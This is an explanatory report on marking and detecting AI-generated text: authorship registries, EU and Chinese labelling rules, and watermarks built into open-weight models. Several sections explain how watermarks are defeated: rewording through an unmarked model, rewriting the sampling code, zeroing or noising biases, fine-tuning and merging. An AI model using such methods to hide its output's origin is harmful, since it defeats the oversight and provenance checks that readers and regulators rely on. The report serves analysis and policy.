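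In one of the memo's examples, a reader sees a post claiming that ginger is 10,000 times more effective than chemotherapy. A search for matches finds fact-checking sites and other unreliable posts, which should make the reader doubt the claim, whoever wrote it. According to the memo, people respond better to context like this than to a label, and propagandists can't opt out because the search doesn't need their cooperation.

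An output log contains what a model generated, while this search covers what people published. If a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote last night, it will be in the log but not on the web. According to the memo, a passage without matches may be original work by a person or a machine. A match doesn't settle who wrote the text either, since the other page could be the source or a copy. Because the search looks for exact wording, rewording defeats it more easily than it defeats a log that compares meaning.

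The memo also proposes an optional, nearly fully public log. AI companies would let search engines index conversations with their free models. Only the answers would appear, with personal details removed, and a matching answer would rank first with a label such as "ChatGPT Record". To make users harder to identify, companies could delete neighbourhood names and shuffle the order of the answers.

This would expose far more than the yes-or-no searches that Krishna and colleagues proposed. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that someone might identify a user by reading several answers together. Its memo considers letting users opt in or out, but notes that this could make the results much less reliable. A student could also avoid the index by paying for a subscription.

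### Who signs and who writes

A columnist can have a chatbot write a column, state in the manifest that a person wrote it, and sign the manifest, and every check will pass. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an image's manifest can claim human authorship and be cryptographically valid even if an AI model made the image. It also describes re-signing attacks, in which someone strips a manifest and attaches another with different claims, and a plagiarist could do the same with an article.

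A signature can still restore one assurance readers used to take from a printed page, that somebody will answer for the words. If Reuters signs a false report, readers know whom to blame, and Reuters has a reputation to lose. For news, that accountability may matter more than who typed the sentences. It doesn't help a teacher, who already knows which student handed in the essay and wants to know how the student produced it.

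### A register of books by people

The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* is a working registry that directly addresses authorship. The Guild, an American writers' organisation, opened it in March 2026 to all authors with books published in the United States. The Authors Guild (2026) wrote in its annual report that readers of how-to books, self-help and genre fiction often don't realise a book is AI-generated until they are well into it.

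To get the Authors Guild's Human Authored certification, an author registers online, passes an identity check by an outside company, signs a licence agreement and pays $10 per title, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Guild members pay nothing and have already had their identity verified. Each book gets a registration number, and the author can print the certification mark on its cover. Translations and audiobook narrations need their own certificates.

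In the agreement, the author attests that the book contains no AI-generated text beyond what the Authors Guild calls a "trifling amount". Authors may still use AI for research, brainstorming, outlining, checking spelling and grammar, and indexing. Because the definition covers only who wrote the prose, a novelist who took the whole plot from a chatbot could still qualify.

The identity check establishes who is claiming to have written the book, but the claim itself rests on that person's word. Lying under a verified name is riskier than lying under an invented one, because the author would be breaking a signed agreement and could be publicly embarrassed. Publishers Weekly reports a limit of ten titles a year without special permission, which would hinder anyone trying to certify hundreds of generated books. A registry could also run a style classifier on a random sample of its books, since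 the best classifiers now very rarely misclassify human writing as AI-generated.

Anyone can look up a title, author or registration number in the Guild's public database. The number of books in the database is unclear. Registration is voluntary, so a title's absence provides almost no evidence about how the author wrote the book.

### Recording the writing as it happens

Some software records how a document was written, so readers don't have to rely only on the author's word. Google Docs keeps a document's version history, and Grammarly's Authorship feature distinguishes text the writer typed from text they pasted or generated with AI. A teacher who sees an essay grow over six hours, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, has good reason to think the student worked on it. If 1,500 words appear in a single paste, the teacher may want to ask where they came from.

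However, the record shows how words got into the document, not who composed them. A student can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out, and a program can imitate human typing, including pauses and corrections. An honest student may paste in a long passage drafted in another program. These records are also intrusive because they preserve sentences the writer deleted. They are fairest when the writer decides whether to keep and show them, for example to answer an accusation.

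A dated draft can also protect a student against framing by showing that an essay is older than the matching entry in a provider's log. C2PA manifests can include a trusted timestamp as "proof of existence". The timestamp covers a hash, so the student could obtain one without revealing the essay. But the timestamp has to predate the log entry, so the student would need to routinely timestamp drafts before showing them to anyone.

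### When a signature exposes a source

Credentials that identify honest writers can also identify people who need to stay anonymous. In July 2026, the human rights group WITNESS published *Reclaiming Trust Together*, a report on this danger with seven scenarios that about thirty experts reviewed. The report groups the causes into misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture and faulty implementation.

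Masnick quotes one of the scenarios, in which a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu that she has never opened. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

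The scenario is about video, but C2PA's method for plain text could cause the same problem for writers. A statement pasted into an email could carry a name in invisible characters, and nothing on the screen would show it.

Removing the name may not be enough. In another scenario, a human rights organisation publishes some footage under its own name and some anonymously. All of it carries the signature of an editing tool that few people in the region use, so a government can connect the anonymous footage to the organisation. Checking a credential can also expose readers, because it may send a request to an outside server, which can record who checked which file, when and from where.

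WITNESS still sees a use for credentials. "Provenance is a key tool for reclaiming trust," said Jacobo Castellanos, the report's lead author, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. The group wants red lines and governance rules in place before the harm occurs. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* also lists surveillance as a possible harm.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes options that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. A photographer could prove that they work for a particular news agency without revealing who they are. If the agency can't identify the signer either, no court can force it to name them. The same approach would work for a reporter's written dispatch. It works poorly for an agency with only two people in the country, and it can't stop a government from banning anonymous signatures. WITNESS warns that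 a state could require journalists to register their identity before their work carries credentials, without any change to the C2PA standard.

A source can always leave a document unsigned. But if most honest publishers sign their work, readers may start to distrust unsigned documents, including those from people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

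## What the law requires and what providers have deployed

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark what their systems produce and to make the marks detectable. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026.

### What Article 50(2) covers

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A secret watermark that nobody could test for would meet the marking requirement but not the detectability requirement.

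A provider is an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). A company that builds a letter-writing service on someone else's model can therefore have its own duty. The law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the company may use the mark that the model's developer adds, but stays responsible for the result. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, by the legal researcher Garina (2026), adds that the duty also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

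The Act lets providers choose the technique. The consultancy TIMEWELL notes that recital 133, an explanatory passage, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints as possibilities. The chosen technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". Regulators must also consider the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

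### Four tests without a pass mark

The Portuguese law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) calls a solution *effective* if people can get a detection result and understand it. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for this.

*Reliable* means that the detector rarely misses AI-generated content or flags other content as AI-generated. The EU's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) asks providers to measure both kinds of error on texts they did not use to build the system. It also asks them to report how the errors vary with a text's length and entropy. An average over easy texts would hide how badly a watermark does on short answers and proofs.

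A *robust* mark survives ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. The second draft counts paraphrasing and deleted characters as ordinary processing. *Interoperable* solutions work across different companies' systems, so a reader doesn't need to know in advance which model might have written a text.

A strict reading of the third test would be a serious problem for text, because paraphrasing hid most of the watermarked texts from detection in experiments by Milis and colleagues. A provider can answer that no better watermark exists and that the Act requires only what is feasible. Regulators have little basis for disputing this yet, because the EU's AI Office has not yet approved common benchmarks. Until it does, companies that sign the Code test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice, according to PLMJ.

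### Exceptions, fines and dates

Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. According to Garina, the European Commission's draft guidelines generally treated spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion as exempt.

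The boundary is unclear for a chatbot, because a request to "make this clearer" can lead it to move a comma or rewrite every sentence. DLA Piper expects the answer to depend on the facts of each case. The boundary matters less for text that is watermarked, because a provider can mark everything its model writes and light corrections will carry almost no signal.

The maximum fine for most companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. PPC Land reports that the lower amount is the limit for small companies and start-ups. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority that supervises the market, which weighs how serious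 the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company acted deliberately.

Systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026. Neither deadline applies retroactively to existing text. Most chatbot text from November 2022 to the summer of 2026 therefore has no watermark, so failing to find one in an essay or web page from those years is little evidence that a person wrote it.

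### What the Code asks for text

The Code of Practice describes a way to reach the goal stated in the Act. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The AI Office published the final version on 10 June 2026. It will review the code at least every two years, according to the code's official page by Bontcheva and colleagues.

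Signing the Code is voluntary but has practical advantages. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are adequate, and authorities in different countries may assess them separately. According to PPC Land, it can also expect more requests for information and may have to compare its measures with the Code point by point. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

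For most content, the Code requires both signed metadata and a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata in the usual sense, so it needs only a watermark. If the chatbot produces a report as a document file, the provider should sign the file's metadata and watermark the text. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, the signed record must state whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated and, if the system knows the time, when the record was made.

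The watermark duty applies only to texts of at least 200 tokens, or about 150 words. According to the Code's glossary, current techniques can mark a text of that length with at least basic reliability, and its drafters expect to lower the limit as methods improve. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector missed about one in five unedited passages on psychology.

Product reviews, social media posts and many scam messages are shorter than 150 words, so the exemption covers much of the writing that readers have most reason to distrust. Providers can still mark these texts, and Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models, whatever its length. A single short message will seldom contain enough evidence for a detector, but someone who collected fifty reviews from one suspicious account could in principle test them together.

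The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) would also have required providers to offer a signed certificate proving that a text was AI-generated, with a certified copy of the output. The second draft only encouraged this. A certificate would help a user prove what a chatbot told them, for example in a dispute over bad medical advice. It wouldn't help identify people who hide their use of AI, because they would never download it.

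Signatories must also prohibit their users from deliberately removing marks, and must not sell or promote tools for doing so. These rules don't bind non-signatories. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that soon after Anthropic announced its watermark, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool and said it could remove the watermark.

### How logging became optional

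The first draft gave output logs a much larger role than the final Code does. It would have had providers "establish and maintain" either fingerprints of their output or logging facilities where needed to make up for deficiencies in metadata and watermarks. Bontcheva and colleagues suggested that direct logging might suit text and fingerprints might suit images. They defined logging as "verbatim recording and indexing of content", which would let anyone look up a known text. This resembles the private log that Knott and colleagues had proposed two years earlier.

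If the wording had survived, it would have applied most obviously to text. Plain text can't hold metadata, and its watermarks are the weakest of any medium, so a regulator could have argued that the deficiencies were permanent and that every large chatbot provider needed a log. Providers could have objected, because the draft also described an alternative to logging, which was to use detectors that look for statistical traces of a model and need no added mark.

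Three months later, the second draft changed "will" to "may" and made logging an "optional supplementary measure". Bontcheva and colleagues told providers to weigh it against privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of running it at scale, and added the privacy limits described earlier.

Those four concerns are the most direct explanation the drafters gave. Another explanation, from their introduction, may also apply. After receiving written comments from hundreds of participants, they said, they had made voluntary any element of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act's obligations, though they didn't name logging in that passage. If cost and privacy were the obstacle, a later version could require a cheaper log that revealed less. But if the drafters thought the Act gave them no power to demand logs, only a new law could require them.

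The final Code kept logging optional. According to PLMJ's summary, the Code treats logs as better suited to text and fingerprints as better suited to sound and images, and considers neither sufficient alone. The second draft would have let a provider keep a privacy-preserving record of texts that people submitted for checking, but the final version requires the provider to delete each submission as soon as the check is done.

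A provider that adds a log therefore takes on the expense and the risks under European privacy law, and must still watermark its output. A company that hasn't signed could argue instead that a log alone satisfies Article 50(2), since recital 133 lists logging among the possible techniques. It would have to explain how an output is "marked" when the only evidence is in a separate database. The argument has some merit, because logs detect edited text better than watermarks do in published tests, and robustness is one of the four legal requirements. But the company would have to persuade several national authorities and risk a large fine, when a watermark would cost it very little.

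### The publisher's separate duty to label

Article 50(4) covers disclosure to readers, who cannot see a watermark. It applies to *deployers*, the organisations or people who use an AI system for more than personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine produced it. Publishers got no extension for older systems, so this duty has applied in full since 2 August 2026.

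The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly. According to PPC Land, the term covers politics, justice, health, consumer safety and economic, scientific or cultural developments that merit debate. An AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision needs a label if it appears on a newspaper's site. A product description usually doesn't need one unless it makes claims about health, safety or sustainability. A student's essay and a private letter fall outside the rule because nobody publishes them to inform the public.

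Under the Code, publishers put the label near the headline, at the top of the text or in the colophon, the block of publishing details. They can use a free EU icon or an equivalent, and the capital letters "AI" are enough. The first draft would have required publishers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" text, but the final version dropped this distinction, according to Freshfields. The basic label therefore doesn't show readers whether a chatbot wrote the whole article or rewrote three paragraphs.

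The labelling duty doesn't apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The guidelines require a reviewer with relevant expertise to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Running a spellchecker or glancing over the page doesn't count. If the publisher uses AI to change the text after the editor has approved it, it counts as AI-generated again and needs a new review or a label.

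This exception may matter more than the rule for news. Russell and colleagues found no disclosure in 193 of 200 AI-flagged articles from American newspapers. Under European law, those articles would not have needed a label either if an editor had checked them. According to Freshfields, publishers have to identify who holds editorial responsibility and document their general review process, but they don't have to record the review of each article. Outsiders can't tell whether an unlabelled AI-generated article was properly checked or is breaking the law.

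A watermark can't be used to tell whether an article legally needs a label. An editor's review removes the publisher's duty to label AI-generated text but not the provider's duty to mark it, so a reviewed article may test positive for a watermark and still be lawful without a label.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

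A company that isn't named still has the duty and may still mark its output, but it has to convince regulators by other means that it complies. For Amazon, whether the text is marked also depends on whose model the customer picks, since Claude's text carries Anthropic's watermark even when a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud.

Among publishers, the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi have signed, but *Le Monde*, *El País* and the German group Axel Springer have not. A newspaper whose editors review everything has little to gain from signing, since it can rely on the exception directly.

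A signature also doesn't show that a company has done what it promised. Meta has published two generations of its TextSeal watermark, and Mistral published TextOrca on 2 December 2026, the day the extension for older systems ended. These papers show that the companies know how to mark text, but not that their chatbots do so. Microsoft offers Claude through its Foundry service, and that text is marked, but the mark is Anthropic's and doesn't show whether Microsoft marks text from its own models.

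### Marking everywhere or only in Europe

The three providers with the clearest public record have made different choices about whose text to mark.

Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, both in its own products and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By early December 2026 it listed 19 supported models, the oldest being Claude Opus 3, released in 2024. When it announced the watermark, Anthropic said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region and would keep looking at other approaches, so it may later stop marking text for users outside Europe.

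Gemini's text had carried Google's SynthID watermark for about two years when *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) announced on 24 July that the company would sign. The announcement presented SynthID as part of Google's existing work on transparency.

In August 2026, OpenAI was already adding SynthID watermarks and signed metadata to images but still described marking text as a goal. It announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October. By December it was marking text in the EU from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent, and it let businesses using its API choose whether to mark their output.

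Marking by region leaves a gap because text generated in one region can be read in another. If a user in Chicago has ChatGPT write a press release and a newspaper in Madrid prints it, the newspaper's readers get unmarked text. The Act covers providers abroad when people use their output in the Union, and a regulator could argue that this includes the press release. OpenAI could reply that it can't know where a text will end up. The courts haven't settled how far this provision extends.

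Letting API customers decide whether to watermark has a firmer legal basis, since a business that builds its own product on the model may itself be a provider. Anthropic marks its customers' output by default but still tells them to assess their own obligations. OpenAI leaves the watermark off unless the API customer turns it on. This difference matters considerably to readers, because a company that mass-produces web pages through OpenAI's API has little reason to turn the watermark on unless it fears action by a European regulator.

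Each company's marks also need a separate detector for now. Anthropic uses Google's method with its own key, so Google can't test for Claude's text. An editor with an anonymous manuscript needs access to three detectors to cover these three companies. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their marks work together, and Freshfields lists three specific options: a shared detector, a standard interface that passes each query to the right detector, or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost fits easily into an image, but in a 200-token text it would need some of the few free word choices that the watermark also uses.

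### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text years earlier. Aaronson's scheme existed in 2022, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had debated the project for about two years and that it had been ready for release for about one. One reason to hold it back was the survey in which nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less. Publicly, OpenAI also said that determined users could easily evade the watermark and that it might stigmatise people who rely on AI to write in a non-native language.

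All three concerns are still valid. Translation removes textGrain, as it removed the older mark, and a Polish engineer who drafts English emails with ChatGPT will now produce watermarked emails. But European law now requires OpenAI's competitors to mark their output too, so OpenAI no longer has to be the first to do so.

The law removes this disadvantage only inside the EU. An American student who wants to avoid a watermark has a reason to prefer ChatGPT to Claude, so Anthropic is taking the kind of commercial risk that OpenAI declined to take in 2024. If many customers choose ChatGPT for this reason, Anthropic will have a strong incentive to find a way to limit its watermark to the EU.

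### China's labels and logs

China regulated the same problem earlier and put more weight on visible labels. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Chatbots and writing tools must put a notice or symbol at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of a text, or display it prominently next to the text on the screen. If users can download or export the text, the file must also contain the visible label.

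Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Text copied from a file into a message loses the metadata, and the user can easily delete the visible notice, although the Measures prohibit malicious removal. For plain text, the European rule therefore provides a more durable but less noticeable mark than the Chinese rule.

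Chinese platforms must also check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell readers when they find one. If the metadata has no label, but the user declares the content AI-generated or the platform detects traces of AI, the platform must warn readers that the content may be or is suspected to be synthetic. The EU's Code places much lighter demands on platforms. Knott and colleagues' proposal to make social media companies check every post is closer to the Chinese approach than the European one.

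The Measures also require providers to keep logs when they supply output without the visible label. Providers may do this at a user's request, once their user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The logs must include information about who received the content, and providers must keep them for at least six months.

The log required by the Chinese rule covers only unlabelled output, and its central purpose is to record who requested that output. Krishna and colleagues proposed almost the reverse, a searchable log that would store every text and conceal who asked for it. The Chinese log helps an official who already has a suspicious text and a provider to question, but it gives teachers and editors nothing to search. It also gives the state a list of people who asked to publish without a label.

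### American state law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and CREATe mentions it as a possible second reason for Anthropic's watermark. As enacted, the California law requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but neither requirement applies to text.

The state laws that cover text mostly regulate conversations. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from using a bot to sell people something or influence their vote while deceiving them about whether it is a bot. Utah requires businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. Both laws protect the person in the chat, but neither helps later readers find out where the chatbot's words came from once someone copies them into an article or an application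 letter.

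## Text from open-weight models and providers outside the scheme

Logs and watermarks depend on whoever runs the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer never receives the prompts or answers, so it has nothing to log. It can supply watermarking software with the model but can't make anyone use it. The downloaded file holds only the model's parameters, or *weights*. A separate program draws each token, and an ordinary watermark is part of that program. Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that a user can rewrite the program to draw from the original probabilities, which removes the watermark with no loss of quality.

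Many people, however, use open-weight models through a company that runs them, and that company could log and watermark the answers like any other provider. The largest models practically require such a host. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which need more than a terabyte of memory even at one byte each. Demand can also exceed what the developer can serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Releasing the weights lets other organisations host and modify the model, and each of them can decide whether to add a watermark.

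### How good the open models are

The best open-weight model is now a few months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases, and Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

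Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Whether open models lag closed ones by three months or ten hardly matters for passing off AI-generated prose as human. In the tests by Russell and colleagues, people who seldom used language models could already only guess whether articles were written by a person or by the models of early 2025. Open models have since passed that level, so someone who switches to one to avoid a watermark gives up very little when writing an essay or a product review.

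Measuring how much text these models write is much harder, and no public count seems to give their share of what people read. Different companies can run the same open model, so no single provider can report a total, and people who run a model on their own machines don't appear in any company's figures. Even a full count of traffic would be a poor guide to what people read, because much of it may come from software processing documents that nobody publishes. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicted that open models would gain a larger share of API use for repetitive automation tasks.

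### How the gap limits detection

Let *s* be the share of AI-generated text that comes from participating providers, and *d* the detection rate for that text. If nobody can detect the rest, the share of all AI-generated text that readers can catch is

*s* × *d*.

Suppose participating providers' models produce 70% of all AI-generated text and their detectors catch 80% of that text. Readers can then identify 56% of all AI-generated text (0.7 × 0.8). If people replace a quarter of the words and the detection rate falls to 17%, as it did in OpenAI's tests of textGrain, that share falls to 12%. Even with perfect detectors, it could not exceed 70%.

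The 70% is an assumption and may be too high, because participating providers don't mark all their text. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU but leaves the watermark off for API customers unless they turn it on. If only half of the participating providers' text carried a mark, the 56% would fall to 28%.

Providers that haven't signed the Code of Practice widen the gap, though it's uncertain by how much. Moonshot and Amazon, the makers of the two leading models in Raschka's comparison, aren't on the European Commission's list of signatories. They must still mark the output of systems they offer in the EU. But a mark helps readers only if they can test for it, and the Code's deadline for making detectors work together binds only signatories.

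A student can also have a participating model, such as ChatGPT, write an essay and then remove most of the watermark by asking an unmarked model to reword it. Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Rewording a 1,000-word essay would cost less than two cents, plus the cost of any reasoning the model does first. A much smaller model on a laptop can reword it for free.

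### Putting the mark in the weights

To keep users from simply leaving out the watermark, a developer can build it into the model itself. Christ and colleagues do this by changing the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Part of each score is a fixed number called a *bias*, which is the same whatever the text so far. The developer draws a random number Δ for every token from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ε, and adds it to that token's bias:

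new bias = old bias + Δ.

The list of Δs is the key. A positive Δ makes a token more likely in every context, and a negative Δ makes it less likely. In the earlier example, "The committee postponed its", suppose "meeting" has a Δ of +0.5, "decision" has −0.5 and the others have 0. The probability of "meeting" rises from 31% to 50%, and the probability of "decision" falls from 46% to 27%. This works like a green list that never changes, except that each word has its own bonus or penalty. Unlike SynthID or Aaronson's scheme, this method permanently changes how often the model uses each word.

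To check a text, the detector lists the different tokens in it, counts each one once and adds up their Δs. For unmarked text with *k* different tokens, the total averages 0 and has a standard deviation of ε√*k*. In the best case, where the model always has many equally good words to choose from, each token in a marked text adds ε² on average. The marked total is then

*k*ε² / (ε√*k*) = ε√*k*

standard deviations above 0. With ε = 0.5 and 100 different tokens, that is 5 standard deviations. Real text gives the model less freedom, so the signal is weaker.

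The developer can also test a model file directly by subtracting the original biases from those in the file and checking whether the differences line up with the key. This could show that a company's supposedly new model is a modified copy, even without any text from it.

### What the proof assumes

Christ and colleagues prove that an attacker can't remove this mark without ruining the model, as long as the attacker knows little about the original biases. The reason is geometric. If the vocabulary has *n* tokens, the biases form a point in *n*-dimensional space, and watermarking moves that point a distance of about ε√*n*. An attacker who knew the direction could move it straight back. Without the key, almost any direction the attacker tries is nearly at right angles to the right one, so the point has to travel much further before the mark disappears. The proof puts that distance at about

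ε*n* / √(log *n*).

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is roughly 60 times as far as the developer moved the point, ignoring constants. A change that large would badly damage the model's writing.

The argument fails if the attacker can learn the original biases. They could read them from an earlier, unmarked release of the same model. Some models, including Meta's Llama series, have no biases in the last layer, so an attacker could remove any that a developer added by setting them to zero. An attacker could also compare how often the marked model and a similar unmarked one use each word, and estimate the Δs from the differences.

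The proof that the mark can be detected in text also assumes that the attacker changes only the last-layer biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who succeeded by changing other parts of the model could use the result to learn how to alter the biases, but they leave a formal treatment to future work. The proof also requires the text to contain enough different tokens and enough free choices between tokens. With ε = 0.3, the guarantee means little for text with fewer than about 125 different tokens. The responses in their experiments were about 300 tokens long, but most contained fewer than 100 different tokens.

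### The tests on OPT

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on stories, essays and code written by OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, two open models from 2022. They measured detection at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, and left out responses with fewer than 20 different tokens. On the smaller model, the detector caught at least 80% of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more. They acknowledge that some ordinary watermarks are easier to detect.

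They then attacked the larger model by adding more random noise to its biases. When the attacker's noise was as large as the developer's, the detection rate stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. When it was twice as large and ε was 1, the detector still identified at least half of the responses, but another language model, used as a judge, scored the writing zero out of 100 for quality, compared with about 60 for text from the unmarked model. With noise five times as large, the model repeated itself so much that most responses contained fewer than 20 different tokens.

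Christ and colleagues also replaced random tokens in the finished text, and the mark survived moderate replacement. These results support the theory for an attacker who changes the biases blindly. But someone who downloads a model is more likely to *fine-tune* it (train it further on new examples), and the experiments didn't cover that.

### What further training does

Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model so that it predicts the new examples better. If those examples are not watermarked, training shifts the model toward ordinary word choices and may gradually undo the preferences that make up the watermark, even if the person doing the training does not know the watermark exists.

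The available evidence on building watermarks into open-weight models is discouraging. Christ and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Chenchen Gu and co-workers trained a model on watermarked text until it produced the watermark without special software. That watermark was much harder to detect than the original, and fine-tuning destroyed it. A change to the last-layer biases might last longer because it doesn't rely on the model learning the pattern from examples, but a developer would have to test this.

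Developers also *merge* models by averaging their weights. If someone averages a model carrying the bias watermark with an otherwise identical unmarked one, every Δ halves. The signal in the calculation above falls from ε√*k* to ε√*k*/2, so the detector needs four times as many different tokens to get the same signal. A mark that was clear in a page of text might now be clear only in a long report. The human rights group WITNESS (2026), which wants marks in open weights to be compulsory, concedes that current techniques don't fully withstand aggressive fine-tuning or merging.

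### Traces of someone else's watermark

A model can also pick up a watermark that its developer never intended. Companies often train a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is called *distillation*. If those answers carry a watermark, some words follow certain others more often than they otherwise would. The new model learns these patterns, so its own text matches the stronger model's key slightly better than chance. Researchers call such a watermark *radioactive*. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal is radioactive, and they propose using this to detect companies that train on a model's output without permission.

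The trace is usually too weak to identify a single text. If the new model inherits 5% of the signal in Aaronson's scheme, then by the formula given earlier, a clear result requires 400 times as many tokens, or 25,600 instead of 64. A provider investigating a competitor can generate that much text from the competitor's model in minutes, but a teacher checking a 1,000-word essay has too little text to test.

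A model can inherit traces of a watermark only if it was trained on marked answers, and later training may remove those traces. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month before Anthropic announced its watermark, so Kimi K3 probably carries no trace of it, even if Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

### What the rules ask of developers

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice would have required signatories to build marks into open-weight models during training, to help companies that build products on those models meet their own legal duties. The second draft dropped the requirement. WITNESS asked the drafters to restore it, arguing that private use of open weights otherwise carries no obligation at any point, and that people who spread disinformation would take advantage of this. In reply to doubts about whether such marks last, it argued that even an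 imperfect obstacle would still hinder misuse.

The final Code is less demanding than the first draft. Freshfields describes its requirements for model-level marking as "softened", and PLMJ says the Code recommends that the model incorporate a watermark. The second draft also relaxed the rules against removing marks for developers that use open licences. They would only have had to state in the documentation that users must not remove the marks.

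The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but according to the Irish law firm William Fry, they remain fully subject to Article 50, including its marking duty. That duty applies to the provider of a finished system, such as a chatbot, while model developers are only encouraged to add marks. A start-up that offers a chatbot based on Moonshot's Kimi in Europe therefore has to mark its text even if Moonshot's weights contain no mark.

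Someone who runs the same model at home for private purposes has no such duty, because they aren't putting a system on the market. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a freelance writer who uses the model for work counts as a deployer. The writer has to label only certain published texts and doesn't have to add a watermark.

### Licences and hosting services

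Knott and colleagues would apply their detection rule to open-source developers too, though they expect it to be harder to enforce because copies spread so easily. They note that most open models are modified versions of a few well-known ones, so the duty would pass down to later versions if the original developers complied and their licences required everyone who modified the model to keep it detectable. They also suggest obfuscating the code that makes detection possible, to make it hard for users to remove.

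A licence that requires watermarking in a model and its modified versions would influence companies that have lawyers and customers, but a developer has little reason to sue a student for breaking it. Obfuscating the watermarking code wouldn't help much either if a user could load the same weights into another program. The watermark would have to be in the weights, but ordinary fine-tuning might remove it, so a company could break the licence by adapting the model to its own documents. At the least, the licence would need to require a new detection test after each modification.

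WITNESS would have the original developer add the mark, people who fine-tune the model preserve it where feasible, and hosting platforms make sure that the models they distribute keep or gain a mark.

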